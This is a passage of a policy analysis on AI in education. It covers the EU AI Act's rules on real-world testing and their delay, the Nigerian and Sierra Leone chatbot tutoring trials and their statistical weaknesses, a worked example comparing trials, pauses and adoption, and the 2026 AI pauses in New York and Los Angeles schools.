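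Refusal is harder to accommodate when a tool works on the whole class. Software that listens to a discussion and sorts pupils into groups will also pick up the voice of a child whose parents refused. The school would have to move that child to another class for those lessons, which looks a lot like a penalty, or switch the microphones off. If the school can do neither, one family's refusal can stop the test in that classroom. Van de Poel worried that a single refusal could block something useful to everyone else, but little is lost here because the company can find another class.

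Refusals can also distort the results. If three of the 28 pupils refuse, and those three would have scored half a standard deviation below the others, the remaining pupils' average is about 0.05 standard deviations higher than the whole class's, so the tool would seem to have helped even if it had no effect. Researchers can avoid this by asking every family for consent before a lottery decides which classes get the tool, so that pupils who refuse are left out of both groups.

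These rights apply only during the test. Once the company puts the finished grader on the market, the Act allows a school to use it on all its pupils without their families' consent, although data protection law may still give parents some say. Pupils therefore have more power over a trial than over a rollout, as they did in South Korea. The European rule is better than the Korean arrangement in one respect, because it at least requires an assessment for the rollout of a high-risk tool.

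### The delay

That assessment is not yet compulsory. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus postponed them by sixteen months. The dates for schools are now:

- **2 February 2025:** the ban on inferring emotions.
- **2 August 2026:** the rules on real-world testing and consent, which the Omnibus did not postpone.
- **2 December 2027:** the duties of sellers and schools for the four education uses.
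- **2 August 2030:** the same duties for older systems intended for public authorities.

A system counts as older if it was already on the market before 2 December 2027. If it is not intended for public authorities, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company that sells a single copy in time can go on selling the same model. A pupil who started at a state secondary school in September 2026 could spend four years there with an essay grader that nobody had to assess.

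Lawmakers postponed the date because the technical standards that set out how companies can comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies. They argued that keeping the old date would have raised costs. The European Union presents the changes as easing compliance without reducing the Act's intended protection.

Unfinished standards are a fair reason to give sellers more time, since a company that has to certify its product against them will produce paperwork of doubtful value. But they don't explain why schools got the same sixteen months. The school in Lyon can write down which pupils an AI grader might treat unfairly, and who will check the marks, without a European standard.

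The delay also gives a company a reason to release its grader before December 2027, tested or not, although frequent updates may bring it under the rules anyway. Until then, a company needs an approved plan and every family's consent to test a grader in classrooms before selling it, but needs neither to start selling it without that test. A law on testing should encourage the opposite, and lawmakers could have prevented this problem by keeping the schools' duty on its original date.

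### Harms the Act can miss

Even when all the duties apply, they concern health, safety and fundamental rights. They work well for the harms they were meant to address, such as a biased admissions program or a false accusation of cheating, where a specific person is wronged and can complain. Pupils who learn less may not notice. In Turkey, the pupils who had used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so they would have had nothing to report.

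An essay grader could satisfy every requirement and still do this kind of harm. It might mark much as experienced teachers do and treat every group of pupils alike, while the pupils learn to write whatever the software rewards. The requirements would not have applied to the Turkish teachers' assistant, which lowered pupils' motivation, because writing lecture notes and exams is not among the four listed uses. The Commission does not class an unsupervised chatbot tutor as high-risk, but the Dutch procedures would require staged trials of one.

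Education is a fundamental right, and the European Commission accepts that badly designed AI systems can violate it. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) argue in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* that AI could affect rights beyond the 23 the Act identifies. A regulator could therefore treat an AI tutor that leaves pupils knowing less as a risk to their rights. This seems unlikely to happen soon, because officials can recognise a child shut out of a school far more easily than a class that learned less than it would have with a textbook.

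The Commission can also add uses to Annex III. Some of the criteria it must weigh apply closely to pupils, including whether people can opt out, whether their age makes them vulnerable, and how reversible the outcome is. But it would first have to show that adaptive tutors threaten health, safety or rights as seriously as the systems already on the list, and there is little evidence on slow harms to learning.

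National governments can require more than the Act's wording suggests. The legal article *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that sellers have the same duties across the Union, while the assessment by public bodies is a minimum that countries may exceed. A country probably can't make every seller of a high-risk tool prove that the tool helps pupils learn. But its education ministry can refuse to buy a tool without such proof, and can tell schools that the assessment they write before first use must include the results of a delayed test taken without the AI.

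## The Nigerian tutoring trial: what waiting costs

A ministry that refuses to buy an AI tool until somebody proves it works protects its students from a bad tool, but keeps them from learning more if the tool is good. How much they lose by waiting depends on how much a good tool can teach them. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a World Bank trial in Nigeria, six weeks of after-school English with a chatbot raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations.

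### Six weeks in Benin City

The trial took place in June and July 2024 in nine public schools in Benin City, the capital of Edo State. The researchers picked schools that had computer labs. The students were in their first year of senior secondary school and typically 15. They used Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4, as did the chatbots in the Turkish trial.

The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions, two a week. About 30 students worked in a lab, with two sharing each computer. Each session after the first covered a topic from the national English curriculum. The teacher gave the pairs an opening prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor and use names and customs from southern Nigeria in its explanations. The pairs continued the conversation on their own while the teacher walked round and kept them on task without teaching them directly. The teachers had trained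 for three days and used the first session to warn students about the chatbot's wrong answers and about relying on it too much. Power cuts and internet failures were common.

Every first-year student could sign up, and 52% did. A lottery assigned 657 of them to the sessions and 671 to a comparison group, which had only its normal classes. As soon as the programme ended, both groups took a multiple-choice test on paper.

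| Outcome | Gain over the comparison group (SD) |
|---|---|
| Whole test | 0.31 |
| English questions | 0.24 |
| Questions about AI | 0.31 |
| Digital skills questions | 0.14 |
| The schools' own end-of-year English exam | 0.21 |

People quote the whole-test figure, but it includes questions about AI, which students who have just spent six weeks with a chatbot would be expected to answer better. The gain in English, the main outcome, was still large at 0.24 SD. De Simone and colleagues cite a review of education trials in poorer countries in which the median effect was 0.10 SD. The result on the schools' own exam is reassuring because the researchers did not write the exam and it covered the whole year's work.

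De Simone and colleagues also describe the six-week gain as equal to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. A blog post, *five recent ai tutoring studies*, traces this kind of claim to a World Bank estimate that a school year in low- and middle-income countries adds only 0.15 to 0.21 SD to literacy. Dividing 0.24 and 0.31 by 0.15 gives roughly 1.5 and 2. The comparison is legitimate, but it sounds dramatic largely because students learn so little in an ordinary year.

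Students at all levels gained, but those who had done better in earlier exams or came from better-off homes gained more. Some of the poorer students had hardly used a computer before. Girls gained far more than boys, though De Simone and colleagues advise caution because a girls-only school that had been behind the others may explain much of the difference.

The result also depends heavily on one school. Without Idia College, which had about a third of the students, the gain on the whole test falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. De Simone and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller sample. But a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise and doesn't normally halve it, so the programme probably did much less in the other eight schools.

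### Extra lessons or the chatbot?

The trial's main limit is that the comparison group got no extra lessons. The sessions added 18 hours of English, or about 13 at the average attendance of 72%. The trial therefore shows that after-school English with a chatbot, a teacher and a partner is better than no after-school English, but not how much of the gain came from the chatbot.

De Simone and colleagues doubt that time with a teacher explains the result, because human tutoring tends to do little unless it is one-to-one or in small groups. That is reasonable, but these students also spent hours reading and writing English with a partner on topics from their syllabus, and they might have gained something from doing that with a good workbook. The researchers suggest that future trials include a group with human tutors and no technology.

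The trial measured how the tutoring sessions compare with no sessions, which is what an official needs to know when deciding whether to pay for more of them. It is a poor guide for an official who wants to put a chatbot into ordinary lessons. If most of the benefit came from the extra hours, a programme with books might do nearly as well and could continue during a power cut.

*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Ghana that gave students a phone with an AI maths tutor for an hour a week during study hall, on top of the normal classes that both groups attended. The gain of 0.36 SD therefore also combines the effect of the tutor with that of extra maths.

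A Google trial in Sierra Leone in late 2025 gave both groups the same amount of maths, so extra hours can't explain its results. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the trial, which covered 1,763 students in 48 maths classes. Half the classes, chosen by lottery, used Google's Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. They gained 0.26 SD more than the other classes, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.49. Google makes the tool, but it registered its analysis in advance and hired an outside firm to write and run the tests. Teachers planned every lesson and students worked in pairs, so this trial also tested the AI in combination with other teaching methods. Here too, the stronger students benefited most.

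### The students who missed the test

In Nigeria, 422 of the 657 students in the programme took the final test (64%), against 337 of the 671 in the comparison group (50%). The main results rest on 654 students, fewer than half of those in the lottery. If the programme made keen students more likely to take the test than equally keen students in the comparison group, the trial would overstate the gain.

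De Simone and colleagues tried to bound the error by removing the surplus of tested students from the programme group, taking out the highest scorers for a pessimistic estimate and the lowest scorers for an optimistic one. They report a range of 0.26 to 0.33 SD for the whole test, which looks too narrow. The surplus is about 22% of the tested students, and removing the top 22% of a bell-shaped distribution lowers its average by nearly 0.4 SD. Allowing for school and earlier scores would narrow the range, but the pessimistic estimate should still be much closer to zero. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the paper's code for the World Bank and reproduced every figure, which confirms the arithmetic but not that the method suits the data.

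By contrast, 93% of the students enrolled in Sierra Leone (1,637 students) took the final test, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials. The Nigerian gain is probably real, but smaller than 0.3 SD.

Nobody appears to have published a later test of the Nigerian students, which matters for the paper's most striking claims. De Simone and colleagues estimate that the benefits are 161 to 260 times the cost of $48 per student, assuming that the gain in English raises wages by 14% over a 40-year career. They also project that a full school year would add 1.2 to 2.2 SD, a larger effect than almost any in education, by assuming that every further session would help as much as the early ones did.

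### The case against delay

Even a gain of 0.15 SD would be worth having, and students go without it while a state delays. If a state adopts a useful tool only after a 15-year-old has left school, she is worse off than she could have been, just as she would be if a bad tool had set her back. Her loss is also easy to miss, because parents are less likely to complain about a good chatbot that arrived two years late than about one that gives wrong answers.

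The loss from waiting is greatest where teachers are scarce. De Simone and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a text suitable for their age. Olawoyin and Idowu (2026), in *AI could help Nigeria, other developing economies achieve century of progress*, report that the World Bank now urges such countries to be optimistic because AI could bring education and other services to billions of people sooner. A World Bank text reposted by eTrade for all, a site on digital trade, says that moving fast may bring mistakes but doing nothing could leave poorer countries further behind.

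Students also use chatbots whatever their schools decide. Contractor and Reyes cite over 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT. A school that delays a well-designed tutor may leave its students with the kind of plain chatbot that lowered exam scores in Turkey.

These are good arguments, but the last two apply to different students. Where teachers are scarcest, many students have no computer and are not using chatbots every evening, so waiting does not expose them to a worse tool. Students who do use chatbots at home usually have a teacher as well. The Nigerian programme also relied on adults. Its budget lists 55 tutors and monitors, including reserves, or one for every 12 students, and it ran only in schools that already had computer labs. A village school without an English teacher would be unlikely to have that many staff or a lab.

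Along with its warning about doing nothing, the World Bank text advises keeping upfront spending low and producing evidence that policymakers can use. Together, these points support starting soon on a small scale.

### The precautionary principle

People who want schools to wait often appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Applied to schools, this means no district should adopt an AI tutor until its maker has shown it is safe.

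The best-known critic of the strong version of the precautionary principle is Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that it is paralysing. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids all of them. He thought people miss this because they notice some risks and overlook others. A school board may worry about a chatbot's mistakes while taking for granted a year in which students learn very little.

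The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version of the precautionary principle in 2006. He argued that planning for the worst case makes sense when nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, when the safe option is good enough that people care little about gaining more, and when the alternatives could have unacceptable results. This answers Sunstein fairly well, and its implications depend on the school. The ordinary lesson may be good enough to count as a safe option in a well-staffed English school, but it is not good enough in a school where a year of schooling adds 0.15 SD.

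The principle is most useful for harms that nobody can undo, such as a leak of children's conversations or a contract that a district can't leave. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting has value in itself when a step is irreversible and better information is on its way. A school can usually make up much of a modest loss of learning over a year, so it makes more sense to weigh that loss against the possible gain.

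### An invented school system

This invented example shows how the weighing works. A school system has 100,000 students a year and is planning for five years. There is a 60% chance that an AI tutor adds 0.1 standard deviations (SD) to each student's learning in a year, and a 40% chance that it takes 0.1 SD away. One student-SD is a gain of 1 SD for one student, or of 0.1 SD for each of ten students.

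The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected gain (student-SDs) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and never check | 5 years × 100,000 × (0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1) | 10,000 |
| Try it on 1,000 students for a year, then adopt only if it works | 4 years × 100,000 × 0.6 × 0.1, plus 20 from the trial | about 24,000 |
| Pause for a year, learn nothing, then adopt | 4 years × 100,000 × 0.02 | 8,000 |

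The trial is worth more because it removes the bad outcome from the last four years. The value of information is the difference in expected gain between deciding with and without what a study would reveal. If the system knew today whether the tutor works, it would adopt it for all five years if it did and never if it didn't, for an expected gain of 30,000. That is 20,000 more than the expected gain from adopting blindly. The trial gains 14,000 of this, and the other 6,000 is lost because students wait a year for a tool that may well be good.

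The pause does worst because it delays any benefit to students without producing evidence about whether the tutoring works. If another school system ran a good trial during that year, pausing would do about as well as running a trial. New York and Los Angeles have kept small pilots running during their pauses, so they could still learn something in that time.

Adopting the tutor without checking beats the trial only when the chance of benefit, p, is above about 83%. Unchecked adoption yields 100,000p − 50,000, and the trial yields about 40,000p.

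The 60% is invented but plausible. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning in programming* (2026) combines ten studies of learning to program and finds an average gain of 0.14 SD, with a margin from −0.18 to 0.47. The effects varied between studies by about 0.5 SD. If the true effects follow a bell curve with that average and spread, about 60% of them are above zero. Some of those studies let students use the AI during the test, which probably inflates the average. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 randomised studies that tested students without AI and found a more encouraging average of 0.19 SD, with a margin from 0.08 to 0.29. But even when the average is clearly positive, a particular tool can do harm.

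A trial need not take a year, either. The Nigerian project held its first meeting in late March 2024 and tested its students in mid-July. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes parallel trials in biology, chemistry and physics, led by people working in schools, that compared an AI tutor called Medly with students' own revision. If a trial of the invented system took one term, a third of a year, it would yield about 28,000. Adopting the system without a trial would then be the better choice only if the chance of benefit exceeded about 94%. However, a short trial misses harms that take longer to appear.

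### Adopting first and measuring

A fourth policy is to give the tutor to everybody now, measure the results well, and drop it after a year if it fails. The first year yields 2,000 on average, and the next four yield 24,000, as they do after the small trial. The total is 26,000, which is 2,000 more than the small trial yields.

In practice "everybody" has to mean nearly everybody, but the system could use a lottery to hold back 1,000 students as a comparison group while barely reducing the total.

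The small trial is better than this policy only if a loss to a student counts more than 1.5 times as much as an equal gain. In the first year, adopting for everyone brings an expected 6,000 units of gain and 4,000 of loss, so the two cancel out if each unit of loss counts 1.5 times as much as a unit of gain.

The effect on exam results doesn't justify weighting losses that heavily. If 80% of students would normally pass an exam, a gain of 0.1 SD for everyone would raise the pass rate by about 2.7 percentage points, and an equal loss would lower it by about 2.9. The loss is therefore only about 1.1 times as bad. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains, but this describes how people react to gambles, and a school system shouldn't necessarily copy it when deciding what children get.

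A better reason to give harm extra weight is that the school makes students attend and gives them the tool. It is therefore more responsible for setting a student back than for failing to offer her something not yet shown to work. MacKay's principle of policy equipoise gives the same result, since it holds that students are owed the best proven policy, which doesn't include an untested tutor. A parent whose child fell behind because of the software would have a stronger complaint than one whose child could have had it a year earlier.

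The objection is that both children end up equally far behind where they could have been. This objection is strongest where the government has also failed to provide a teacher, because the government is then partly responsible for the low starting point and can hardly call leaving students there the cautious choice. A weight of 1.5 or even 2 seems defensible for a well-staffed school system, and a weight close to 1 for schools where students are learning very little.

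Two practical considerations favour the small trial, even when losses and gains count equally. The first is that the system might not drop a tool that failed. After a year, teachers will have rebuilt their lessons around it and the minister will have praised it in speeches. If the chance of the system keeping a harmful tutor for the remaining four years is more than about one in eight, adopting it for all students loses its advantage. South Korea dropped its AI textbooks quickly, but only after a change of government.

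The example leaves out the cost of the programme. De Simone and colleagues estimate that a full year would cost $124 per student. At that price, the invented system would spend $12.4 million in the first year if every student took part, or $124,000 on a trial of 1,000. A free tool that teachers can switch off is a much better candidate for adoption before a trial.

### When the trial gets it wrong

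The example has so far assumed that a trial always gives the right answer, but real trials can be wrong. The Sierra Leone trial gives a rough idea of the likely error, because it had 871 students in the AI classes, close to the example's 1,000. Its margin of error implies a standard error of about 0.12 SD. If a tutor's true effect were a gain or loss of 0.1 SD, a trial that precise would get the direction right only about 80% of the time.

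A system that followed such a trial would sometimes reject a good tutor and sometimes adopt a bad one, so its expected gain would fall from 24,000 to about 16,000. That is still more than the 10,000 expected from adopting without checking. The trial would have to be right about 65% of the time to match unchecked adoption. If it were right only half the time, the expected gain would be 4,000, less than the gain from the pause.

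With four times as many classes, the standard error would halve and the trial would lead to the right decision about 96% of the time. The expected gain would be about 22,000, for a trial with about 3,500 users, or 3.5% of one year's students. The original trial was therefore too small, and a system that keeps its trial that small to protect students exposes far more of them to the risk of a wrong decision afterwards.

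The possibility of a wrong answer also favors adopting first, at least if the same number of classes go without the tutor. With only 24 classes going without it, nearly all the uncertainty comes from those classes, so the comparison is right about 89% of the time and the expected gain is about 21,000. Adding classes helps the small trial more, but adopting first still does better.

The Nigerian students had volunteered, and the researchers tested them within days. Even if the results are accurate, neither that trial nor the one in Sierra Leone shows what happens when reluctant students use a chatbot for a whole year, or how much they remember the following year. Ghahramani writes in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026) that Google is running further trials in other countries, which should at least show whether students there make similar gains.

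Edo State has better evidence than the invented system and less to lose, since its students were already learning slowly before the chatbot. It could reasonably offer the sessions in many more schools at once, using a lottery wherever volunteers outnumber computers. A third group should get the same after-school hours with a teacher and a workbook but no AI, and all three groups should take another test six months later.

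## New York and Los Angeles: a pause with small pilots

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States stopped most of their pupils from using generative AI at school for a year. New York City kept five small pilots in its high schools, while Los Angeles blocked the tools in every grade. Because pupils can miss out on learning while schools wait, a pause needs a justification just as a trial does. The best justification is that a school system can use the time to find out whether the tools work. If it learns nothing during the year, it will have no better evidence when it faces the decision again in 2027.

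### From a traffic light to a pause

Both districts had restricted AI before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York did so the following month, according to *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). By May 2023, New York's schools chancellor wanted to embrace the chatbot. The block had begun only about four months earlier, which was hardly enough time to learn how it had affected pupils. By August, the Los Angeles superintendent was considering looser rules.

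On 25 March 2026 New York published draft guidance that sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green. Red uses were forbidden, and included letting a chatbot assign grades or write the education plans of pupils with disabilities. Lesson planning was green. Nearly everything pupils might do with AI was yellow, which left the decision to their teachers. The draft said that "the question is not whether AI belongs in schools". Remapping Debate's *NYC DOE* (2026), a hostile commentary published the next day, replied that the question was exactly whether AI belongs in schools, and also at what age and how much.

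The draft also conceded that nobody fully understands AI's long-term effects on how children learn. More than 1,500 parents, teachers and campaigners signed a petition for a ban, and according to News 12 they called this the draft's one indisputable statement. In April, supporters of the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, rallied for a two-year moratorium (Touré, 2026, *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools*). GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reports that in June, 29 of the 51 city council members complained that the guidance had not involved parents and teachers enough and did not deal with data privacy. The chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark" and paused software purchases over the summer. He and Mamdani announced the one-year pause on 2 September.

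Reich, who has studied education technology for more than two decades, attributes the reversal to politics, because no important research result appeared between March and September. He is probably right, but the city didn't need a new finding of harm to justify a pause, since it had already admitted in its own draft how little anyone knew. The lack of new research is a better reason to ask what the city will do with the year than to question the pause.

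### What New York stopped and what it kept

The pause covers generative AI that pupils use themselves, from the city's classes for two-year-olds to grade 8. It affects nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of enrolment, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). Officials are switching off the AI features of 38 programs that schools already had, including Amira, which listens to children read aloud and gives them feedback. The city has also banned companion chatbots, which offer emotional support, in every grade.

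The pause has several exceptions. Pupils with disabilities keep any assistive technology in their legally binding plans, and English learners keep the tools they need to follow lessons. High school pupils on career courses may use AI that the work requires, with a teacher supervising. Every high school pupil must also take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its biases and its proper uses.

New York still lets teachers use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade pupils or decide on their placement or promotion. It forbids some uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk but does not ban. It still allows the kind of use that lowered pupils' motivation in the second Turkish trial, in which teachers wrote their materials with an AI assistant.

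The five pilots are for grades 9 to 12. The table combines the limits from the mayor's office and New York City Public Schools.

| Tool | What pupils do with it | Limit for each pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence, in English | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Get step-by-step coaching in maths, in class only | 20 minutes a week |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise on texts or videos the teacher has picked | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
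| Playlab | Use apps made for an assignment and check AI output for bias | About 45 minutes a week, two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Design AI solutions to local problems | One period a week for a semester |

The pilots may involve at most 50,000 pupils, with no more than five classes per school and one class per pupil. Any high school can apply, and officials choose among the applicants. They had not yet chosen when term began, according to *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026). The city promises to send guidance to families with a child in a pilot class, but the policy does not mention asking their permission.

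### What the software review checks

Before a school can use a program, the city puts it through a review called ERMA (Enterprise Request Management Application). Under state law the vendor must sign an agreement about pupils' data, explain what it collects and meet recognised security standards, which helps protect against leaks.

ERMA doesn't cover bias or teaching value. The city says it is committed to building the capacity to judge "algorithmic bias, equity impact, and instructional effectiveness". The mayor promised more, announcing an exhaustive review of every tool that would include evidence of its effect on teaching. Until the city builds that capacity, a chatbot that does pupils' homework for them could pass ERMA if its owner encrypted the results. For the five pilots, officials also considered whether pupils would do their own thinking, but that is a judgment about a tool's design,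 and they have published no evidence that the tools work.

A review at purchase also misses whatever the vendor adds afterwards. Samuels has acknowledged that schools may have AI beyond the 38 programs because companies keep adding it in updates, and he wants vendors to tell the city when they do. Michael Mulgrew, president of the teachers' union, objected that the policy leaves schools to discover after the fact whether their software complies. The city could require this notice in its contracts and test each update with scripted conversations. With more than 800,000 pupils, it has more power to insist on this than almost any other buyer of school software.

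### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles pause also lasts a year and covers all of the district's estimated 378,000 pupils. Software now blocks generative AI on district-issued laptops and tablets, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026). The announcement surprised the school board, and parents who had come to a committee meeting to ask for a pause had to rewrite their speeches on the spot.

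The Los Angeles district had reason to be wary, because Ed, the AI platform it launched in March 2024, later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). A committee is now reconsidering how pupils, teachers and schools should use AI. But the district seems to have announced nothing like New York's pilots, and Reich describes its policy as a complete ban. Los Angeles will therefore produce no evidence of its own this year on how a tool affects pupils, unless it studies the effects of the block.

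### Longer, wider or not at all

Many campaigners want a pause longer than a year. In April a coalition led by the nonprofit Fairplay called for five years, according to MarketScale, a trade site. New York's AIM Coalition of parents, teachers and pupils wants two years, and objects to the pilots, the light limits on staff and the lack of measures for judging tools. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the same union caucus as one of the coalition's members, told Mills Rodrigo that the policy should cover high schools because teenagers are "extremely vulnerable", particularly to treating chatbots as therapists. The ban on companion chatbots partly addresses that worry, at least on school devices.

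Kelly Clancy, who founded a parents' group that campaigned for the pause, says the pilots will make high school pupils "guinea pigs for big tech". In *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, Alyson Klein (2026) quotes her objection that the pilots come before any proper framework. The risk to each pupil looks small, since most will use a vetted tool for less than an hour a week under a trained teacher, and many already use far less restricted tools at home. Clancy's complaint is stronger if nobody measures the results, because pupils would then bear the risk without anyone learning from it.

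In California, a teachers' union has asked the governor for a statewide pause. In November it called for a three-year pause on AI in kindergarten to grade 8, according to Yam News's *加州教師工會籲公立國中小暫停導入 AI 三年* (2026). On 2 December its president, Jeff Freitas, wrote in CalMatters' *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026) that the pause should last until lawmakers guarantee training, privacy and a say for teachers, and forbid schools from replacing them with AI.

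These are reasonable things for a union to want, but the state could grant all of them without anyone finding out whether AI helps pupils learn. Freitas also writes that children should not be "AI's lab rats", but his union cites the 17% loss in exam scores from the Turkish maths trial, which researchers found by giving some pupils a chatbot and others none.

The Massachusetts Teachers Association, which offers its members sample resolutions for local school committees, wants AI kept out of public education "until we fully understand its risks and dangers" (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit*, 2026). People still don't fully understand the risks of television, so a pause on those terms might never end. The Action Network petition *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI* has a better aim, to use the two years to build a rigorous way of assessing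 AI tools before they enter classrooms. That work could start now with the ERMA gaps.

Critics of the pauses say that pupils will use AI at home anyway. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, points out that a school can control its own devices but not a pupil's phone, and thinks teaching pupils when to use AI may matter more than restricting it. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, says that richer families will teach their children to use AI while poor children in New York suffer without it.

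Brizard's argument holds only if early access is an advantage, which depends on the kind of access. In the Chinese data on secondary pupils, AI use was associated with better homework and worse exam results, so a child using a plain chatbot unsupervised may not be ahead. Supervision is probably scarcer than access, and a parent who can check whether a 12-year-old did her own algebra helps more than a subscription. Schools could make up for some of the difference in supervision between children, but only if they use AI well, and the pause prevents that for a year. It is hard to say how much pupils lose because officials admit they have little hard data on how much AI city schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

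Most New Yorkers seem to support the pause. In an October poll of 1,429 registered voters, 79% backed it, though nearly half lacked confidence that public schools were preparing pupils for a job market dominated by AI. A charter school advocacy group paid for the poll, according to *As NYC limits AI in classrooms* (Olander, 2026). Charter schools are publicly funded but independently run, and the pause doesn't apply to them. Several are expanding their use of AI, so the group had little reason to exaggerate support for the pause.

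### What the pilots can show by April

The Technology in Schools Coalition, a new advisory body of pupils, parents, teachers, officials and experts, will recommend a policy in April 2027. The mayor's office wants it to assess both the pause and the pilots. In September Reich urged the city to publish, within weeks, which outcomes it would measure, who its research partners were and how the findings would change next year's policy. In late November the city was still developing what it calls a "limited evaluation plan", and it does not appear to have published the plan or any results.

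Even a good plan would now be late. If pilot classes started in mid-October and researchers tested them in mid-March, pupils would have had about twenty school weeks, or five hours of Quill at 15 minutes a week. The Nigerian sessions raised English scores by 0.24 SD in about 13 hours of attendance, so a tool that taught as much per hour would add about 0.09 SD. Because of the strict limits that make the pilots safe, their effects would be hard to detect.

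The pilots are still big enough to detect an effect of that size, if the city organises them properly. Suppose 40 high schools each offered ten English classes of 25 pupils for Quill, and a lottery gave it to five of the ten. Then 5,000 pupils would use the tool, a tenth of the city's cap, with another 5,000 for comparison. If a fifth of the variation in scores lies between classes, the standard error is about 0.05 SD, and the trial would detect a gain of 0.09 SD only about half the time. Adjusting for earlier test scores might halve the standard error, and the trial would then rarely miss a gain of that size.

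The city plans to choose schools by application, which makes that comparison impossible without a lottery. Schools that apply will differ from those that don't, as the Korean schools that signed up did, and officials may pick the strongest applicants. Reich proposes comparing Quill classes with similar classes that don't use it, which has the same weakness if teachers volunteer. He also suggests comparing essays from 2023 and 2027 on the same assignment. That would work only for essays written in class, because a chatbot used at home may have shaped a 2027 homework essay more than Quill did.

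The tests should cover what the five tools are meant to change. At a minimum the city would need to record:

- how many minutes pupils really spend on each tool, since most Korean pupils barely opened their AI textbooks
- how they do in reading, writing or maths without AI, at the end and again some weeks later
- whether they still like the subject and keep trying when it gets hard
- how much they use other AI at home, in pilot classes and comparison classes alike.

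Playlab and Intel's program are harder to judge, because pupils use them to learn about AI more than to learn English or maths, and Reich expects little effect from Playlab on test scores. The city could give pupils a chatbot's answer containing several errors and count how many they find. Somebody independent of the five companies should run these evaluations. Researchers at New York University's education school are nearby and know the subject, since they are already studying how to prepare teachers to teach about AI critically (NYU Steinhardt describes the project). Google.org and the Fund for Public Schools fund that work, but the money for the pilots should come from elsewhere.

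The April deadline is also awkward because it falls before most high school students take their state exams in June. The coalition could report on use and early results in April and add the exam results in July, still in time for the next school year.

### The children the pilots leave out

The larger problem is that New York stopped AI for children up to about 14 but is testing it on older pupils. Even if Edia helps 16-year-olds with algebra, the coalition still won't know whether Amira helps six-year-olds learn to read. The pilots also include only pupils in general education classes, while many pupils with disabilities continue to use AI tools under the exceptions, with no study planned.

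The pause itself won't show much either. It began in all city schools at once, leaving none without it to compare against, and the charter schools that use AI are a poor comparison because they chose to use it. In the same month, the city told teachers to give no individual screen time before grade 3, and recommended daily limits of 30 minutes in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. If fifth-graders read better next summer, nobody will be able to tell whether the pause or the reduced screen time caused the improvement.

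Researchers could learn something about the younger children inexpensively by comparing changes in reading scores at schools that lost Amira this year with changes at schools that never had it. Both groups got the new screen limits, which exempt reading assessments. The schools that had bought Amira may differ from the rest, so this comparison would be weaker evidence than a lottery, but several years of earlier scores would show whether the two groups had been following similar trends. The city would first have to publish which schools used which programs, and in early September it had not even named all 38.

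### What would justify the year

A pause that ends after a year makes sense only if the school system expects to know more by then. A defender could argue that the pause needs no research, because if AI is more likely to harm young children than to help them, schools should keep it out whether or not anybody learns anything from the pause. That argument is reasonable, and may well be correct for the youngest pupils, but it supports a ban that lasts until someone produces good evidence. Even Reich, who finds the rules too strict for teenagers, has few complaints about the bans in the lower grades, where there is little evidence that education technology works and children have plenty else to learn.

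A pause can also keep a school system from committing to AI too early. Remapping Debate notes that New York kept balanced literacy, a flawed method of teaching reading, for perhaps twenty years because the people and vendors who had built it up kept defending it. Pausing AI before the same thing happens has some value, whatever the evidence shows, but that value shrinks each year if companies keep adding AI to software schools already own.

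The strongest reply is that New York and Los Angeles can learn from other districts. Gwinnett County in Georgia is running schools built around AI, and other districts are trying nearly everything between that and a pause. If one of them ran a good trial this year, New York could use the result, but the smaller districts have too few classes to detect a modest effect. New York and Los Angeles have well over a million pupils between them, so they would be waiting for trials from districts less able to run them.

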